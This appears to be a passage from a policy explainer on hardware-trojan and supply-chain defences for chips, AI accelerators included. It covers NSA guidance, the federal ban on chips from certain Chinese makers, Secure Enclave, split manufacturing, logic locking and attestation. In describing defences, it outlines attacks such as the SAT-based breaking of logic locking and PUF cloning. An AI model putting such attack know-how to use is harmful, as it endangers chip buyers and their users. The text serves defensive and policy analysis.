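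The level also determines which attacks the program has to guard against. NSA rates an attack by what it requires of the attacker, including access, technology and investment, and by its usefulness, which depends on its effect and how well the attacker can aim it. The most demanding attacks on NSA's scale need several hard-to-reach points of access and the backing of a nation. NSA also considers "blind" attacks, which are difficult to aim or control. Heidary and Joardar's aging attack is probably one, because the attacker cannot choose which accelerators will fail or when. For Level 3 systems, NSA recommends a full risk analysis to decide which blind attacks matter.

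Basing the levels on harm makes sense when nobody knows how common trojans are, but it can lead a program to spend a lot of money guarding against an attack that no one has attempted.

Congress had a panel of 27 experts review the Pentagon's efforts to measure assurance, and in 2023 the panel found that combining those efforts with the Trusted Foundry program could reduce the risks of commercial supply chains, Executive Gov reports.

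### The 2026 reports on custom chips

The NSA's first detailed guides covered FPGAs, which are heavily used in military equipment. On August 25, 2026, the agency added two reports on ASICs: a threat catalog with 18 categories of compromise and a guide to Level 1 best practices. Guides for the two higher levels are still to come, according to *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* (Jamison, 2026).

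The guide offers several mitigations for most problems, and each program chooses among them. According to Rambus, the guide keeps the requirement to use trusted suppliers and recommends extra checks wherever part of the work happens outside them. These checks can differ greatly from one stage to another.

An attacker can alter a chip's requirements, for example from inside a company that handles them for many customers. MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization that catalogs attacks, describes an attacker who sees several customers' requirements and targets one customer. It recommends that suppliers strictly control changes to both requirements and designs. If every change needs a named author and a second person's approval, an intruder cannot quietly edit a document, although two dishonest colleagues working together still could.

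An attacker at a vendor of third-party IP can hide a trojan in a circuit that the chip's designer licenses. According to PQShield's *NSA releases best practices for security in ASIC development*, the NSA catalog treats all such circuits as untrusted and calls for independent verification. NSA has also published a separate review process for third-party IP at each of its three assurance levels. Designers can also isolate a licensed block, for instance by giving a memory interface no connection to the circuit that stores the keys.

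An attacker at the foundry or mask shop can edit a chip's layout after tape-out, when the design team sends it off for manufacturing. PQShield reports that the Level 1 guide calls for checks on the layout at this stage. The foundry has legitimate reasons to alter the file, such as correcting for the way light blurs small shapes, so the checks have to distinguish these changes from malicious ones. They would catch added gates, but not changes a process engineer makes to a machine's settings.

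Rambus and PQShield both sell products that customers might buy to follow the guidance, so they have a reason to stress its importance. However, Rambus also notes that the guide primarily addresses packages with a single die and excludes the firmware and software that run on the chip. An AI accelerator with several dies and stacks of memory would therefore be mostly outside the guide's scope, even if the Pentagon had ordered it as a custom part.

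### The ban on certain Chinese chips

Section 5949 of the defense act for fiscal year 2023 again restricts chips by maker. From December 23, 2027, federal agencies may not buy electronics that contain chips from three Chinese companies: the foundry SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The ban also covers their subsidiaries and affiliates, and the government can add companies with ties to the governments of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. For critical systems, the law also bans products that merely use other electronics containing these chips, such as a ground station that controls a drone.

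The FAR Council, which writes the purchasing rules for most federal agencies, proposed the detailed rules on February 17, 2026, in *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services*. It justifies the ban partly by citing the many opportunities to insert backdoors and malicious firmware during production, and argues that the difficulty of finding and dealing with them "grows exponentially after integration" into a product.

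Before bidding for a contract, a company would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into its products and certify that they contain no banned chips. It could search suppliers' websites or ask the suppliers. A company that later discovers or suspects a banned chip would have 72 hours to report it, although the law itself allows up to 60 days. Companies that report promptly would get protection from civil liability, but those that made the product themselves would also have to make a documented effort to remove the chips.

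The FAR Council estimates that the rule would cost $1.86 billion over ten years, including $530 million in the first year. About 45,900 contractors and 229,500 of their suppliers would have to check their products. The estimated first-year cost of the inquiry works out to roughly $1,100 per contractor and $380 per supplier. This might pay for some emails and a few hours of reading, but not for opening chips in a laboratory.

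The total may also be too low. The FAR Council expects 5% of the contractors and suppliers that check to find banned chips in what they planned to sell. But its figure of 2,295 companies is 5% of the contractors alone. Including the suppliers would raise it to about 13,800. At the assumed $50,000 each, the first-year cost of replacing products that companies resell or use would rise from $115 million to almost $690 million.

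Agencies could keep equipment they already own and buy spare parts for it. Commercial products with no available alternative would get an extra year, until December 2028, and agency heads could grant renewable waivers of up to two years. Inside Government Contracts reports that in 2024 the FAR Council thought up to 20% of the semiconductors in the affected products might not comply with the rule. Many companies may therefore need the extra time.

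Comments on the FAR Council's proposed rule closed on April 20, 2026, and a final rule does not appear to have been issued yet. *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls the proposal the second-to-last step.

The ban would hardly affect AI accelerators. The law doesn't name TSMC, which makes NVIDIA's GPUs, or the South Korean and American companies that make their high-bandwidth memory. The ban would cover Huawei's AI chips, which SMIC makes, but US agencies are unlikely to want those. The ordinary memory and solid-state drives in an AI server are more likely to cause problems. Because the rule includes commercial computing services, a cloud company that rents servers to an agency would probably have to find out who made these parts.

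A rule based on a chip's origin also doesn't separate clean chips from trojaned ones. It would exclude a harmless memory chip from CXMT and admit an American chip that a dishonest engineer had altered. It may still reduce the risk, because the Chinese government can put more pressure on a Chinese company than on a foreign one, and Crypto AG showed how useful a cooperative vendor is to a spy agency.

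### Secure Enclave and production in the United States

In September 2024, the government chose Intel for Secure Enclave, a program worth up to $3 billion to make advanced chips for the military. *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply* (Albon, 2024) describes its aim as a complete domestic production route for military needs. The Pentagon had agreed to pay $2.5 billion of this, according to Fortune, but withdrew in February 2024. Congress then left the Commerce Department to cover the full cost, which it had to do with money from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes US chip production.

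Secure Enclave follows a research program called RAMP-C, in which the Pentagon paid companies to try Intel's 18A process, the company's most advanced at the time. Albon explains that RAMP-C was meant to show that the military could safely use a commercial factory instead of a closed, high-security one. In July 2026, Intel announced that RAMP-C was complete and that defense companies had made and tested early prototypes. Intel has not published a security evaluation that outsiders could use to judge how well the method would stop an insider.

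NVIDIA was among the companies that ran test chips, and it later bought $5 billion of Intel's stock. But it has not committed to manufacturing its chips at Intel, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others*. Secure Enclave therefore doesn't protect the GPUs that most AI companies use. ORF America calls it a "necessary but insufficient" first step even for the military.

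Some accelerator production has moved to the United States anyway, mostly because of supply and trade policy. The National Academies had reported that 0% of US factory capacity was leading-edge, defined as below 10 nanometers. In October 2025, NVIDIA and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer from TSMC's factory in Arizona. At that time, such wafers still had to go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging. TSMC plans packaging plants in Arizona, and the packaging company Amkor began building one there in 2025, with production due to start in early 2028. No reliable public figure appears to exist for the share of the world's accelerators that the United States now fabricates or packages.

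Production in Arizona makes it easier for US authorities to vet staff and investigate incidents. But as long as the wafers are packaged in Taiwan, they make an extra journey across the Pacific and more people handle them. Hackers can also reach an Arizona factory over the internet as easily as one in Taiwan.

### Hiding a design from the factory

Designers who have to use a foundry they don't trust can try to hide how the chip works, and one method is split manufacturing. An advanced foundry makes the chip's lower layers, which contain the transistors and the finest wires. A trusted factory with older equipment then adds the thicker wires above them. An attacker at the advanced foundry sees the gates but not all of the connections between them, so it should be hard to find the privilege bit that a trojan like A2 targets.

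An attacker can guess many of the missing connections because design software places connected gates close together to keep the wires short. In 2013, Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri used this pattern to recover 96% of the missing connections in their test circuits. A designer can move some gates to mislead the attacker, but this lengthens the wires and slows the chip. The two factories also have to align their layers precisely and agree on who pays when a wafer fails. A process engineer who only wants to make a wire wear out early may not need to know what the wire does.

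Logic locking hides the design by adding gates that each take one bit of a secret key as an input. Some, such as XOR gates, invert a signal if the key bit is 1. Others invert it if the bit is 0, so an attacker can't assume the right key is all zeros. With the wrong key, the chip gives wrong answers. *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (2019), an overview of the subject, explains that the key is loaded after manufacture, so the foundry never needs to see it.

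A 64-bit key has too many possible values to try one by one. In 2015, Subramanyan, Ray and Malik found a shortcut for an attacker who has the locked design and a working, unlocked chip. Software searches for an input for which different keys give different outputs. The attacker tries this input on the working chip and rules out every key that gives a different output from the chip's. If each test eliminates half of the remaining keys, 64 tests are enough. Their method broke most of the locking schemes known at the time.

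Later schemes arrange the circuit so that each test rules out very few keys, perhaps only one. But a wrong key then spoils the output for very few inputs, so a stolen chip with the wrong key works almost perfectly. Researchers have also broken some of these schemes by finding and removing the extra circuitry.

Locking has one advantage against trojans that it lacks against piracy. A foundry making the first batch of a new chip has no unlocked copy to test, so an attacker there would have to work from the layout alone. By the second batch, the attacker may be able to buy an unlocked chip to test.

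The key also has to stay secret inside the finished product. *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* notes that secure memory for such keys was still under development, and that the method assumes trustworthy designers and design software. Rekhi and colleagues study collusion for both this method and trojans. Collusion can defeat the method completely, for example if an employee who loads the keys passes one to the foundry.

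Neither method is an obvious fit for AI accelerators. Split manufacturing would require TSMC to hand half-finished wafers to another factory. Locking might hide the control circuits, but a large grid of identical multiply-and-add units is easy to recognize. An attacker who wants a trojan to change a model's weights or answers needs to find little else.

### Proving where a chip came from

A buyer may also want proof that a chip is the one its maker shipped. Attestation can provide this if the maker gives each chip a private key and publishes a certificate for the matching public key. The buyer then uses the public key to check the chip's signature. The chip can also sign a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of its firmware, which the buyer can compare with the hash of the approved version. Recent NVIDIA data-center GPUs support such checks.

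Some chips derive their key from tiny manufacturing differences instead of storing it. For instance, some memory cells tend to start up as 0 and others as 1, in a pattern that varies from chip to chip. Engineers call this a physical unclonable function, but in 2013 Helfmeier and colleagues cloned one by using a focused beam of charged particles to modify a second chip so that it produced the same pattern as the first.

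Cloning a chip this way requires a well-equipped laboratory. Stealing the key can be much cheaper, as the TEE.fail attack on server processors showed. Even if the key stays secret, attestation can't reveal a trojan inserted at the foundry.

Provenance records can list who designed, fabricated, packaged and tested a chip, and who has owned it since. If investigators discover tampering at one factory, they could use good records to work out which servers to remove. But the records are only as reliable as the people who write them, and a seller can attach a genuine record to a different part. The link between record and part is stronger if the record identifies the chip by its cryptographic identity instead of the number on a sticker, but many small components on a circuit board have no such identity.

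The FAR Council considered requiring a hardware bill of materials, which lists a product's components and where they came from. It decided against this for now because of the cost and because few electronics companies use such lists. Contractors will rely largely on certificates from their suppliers, and the government will have less information for checking those certificates.

NIST held a workshop on these problems and summarized it in a report, IR 8532. The experts' main topics included measures of security that use shared reference data for testing components, and automated tools for protecting chip production. Shared reference data would be useful because today's detection scores depend heavily on trojans that researchers invented themselves. Persuading companies to share data from modern commercial chips will be the hard part, because that data could also help a competitor or an attacker.

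### What applies to AI accelerators

Very little of this work applies to the chips in a typical AI data center. NSA's levels cover custom components in defense systems, which excludes off-the-shelf GPUs as well as TPUs, which Google designs for its own data centers.

In 2022, NSA listed guides for commercial off-the-shelf parts at all three levels among those "available and anticipated". As of December 2026, NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* lists 14 reports, none of them a guide to commercial parts. The delay is understandable, because the guides for custom chips involve controlling requirements, reviewing licensed circuits and checking layouts. Someone who buys a finished GPU can't do any of this and has to rely on NVIDIA to have done it.

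NVIDIA and other designers probably follow many of these practices already, but they publish little about them, so customers can't tell how thorough the checks are or whether they would work against a determined employee.

### Should the rules cover accelerators?

The main argument for extending the rules is that a trojan in one of NVIDIA's GPUs could reach most large AI companies and the military, which increasingly depends on the same chips through cloud services. Individual customers can't inspect the design, but one group of reviewers with access to it could do so for all of them. If a review cost $50 million and the designer sold two million of the chips, it would add $25 to the price of each, compared with the $30,000 that an accelerator can cost.

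A review before production could also find accidental flaws, which are far more common than trojans. This strengthens the case for the rules, because the money would not be wasted even if no one ever tried to insert a trojan.

The most practical objection is delay. NVIDIA releases a new generation of data-center GPUs about once a year, so a six-month review of the finished design would take up half the time before the next one. Reviewers could work alongside the designers instead, but this would give more people access to the company's most valuable secrets, and a corrupt reviewer could steal the design or help an attacker choose where to change it.

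The government also has little bargaining power. A designer with more orders than it can fill might rather lose a small federal contract than slow production for its other customers. If the chips failed the review, agencies would have almost nothing to buy in their place and would probably grant waivers. The trusted-supplier rules and section 5949 both allow waivers in such cases.

Opponents can also argue that the money would do more good elsewhere, because data centers have management controllers with known flaws that attackers can exploit without altering a chip. This is a strong argument against copying the full military system, with its accredited factories and background checks, for every commercial accelerator. It is weaker against inexpensive requirements, such as signed firmware, a cryptographic identity for each chip and records of which factories handled it. These requirements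 also help against counterfeits and stolen equipment, which are known problems.

Large cloud companies have more influence over chipmakers than the Pentagon does, and they have begun to use it. In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra, an open design for the small circuit that checks a chip's firmware and proves the chip's identity. Anyone can read the design, so customers can check for themselves how it works, although confirming that the silicon matches is harder. Since 2023, an industry program called OCP S.A.F.E. has arranged for independent laboratories to review the firmware of data-center devices and share a summary with buyers. A similar program for accelerator circuits would let outside experts examine the design without disclosing it to every customer, but NVIDIA and its competitors would have to agree to take part.
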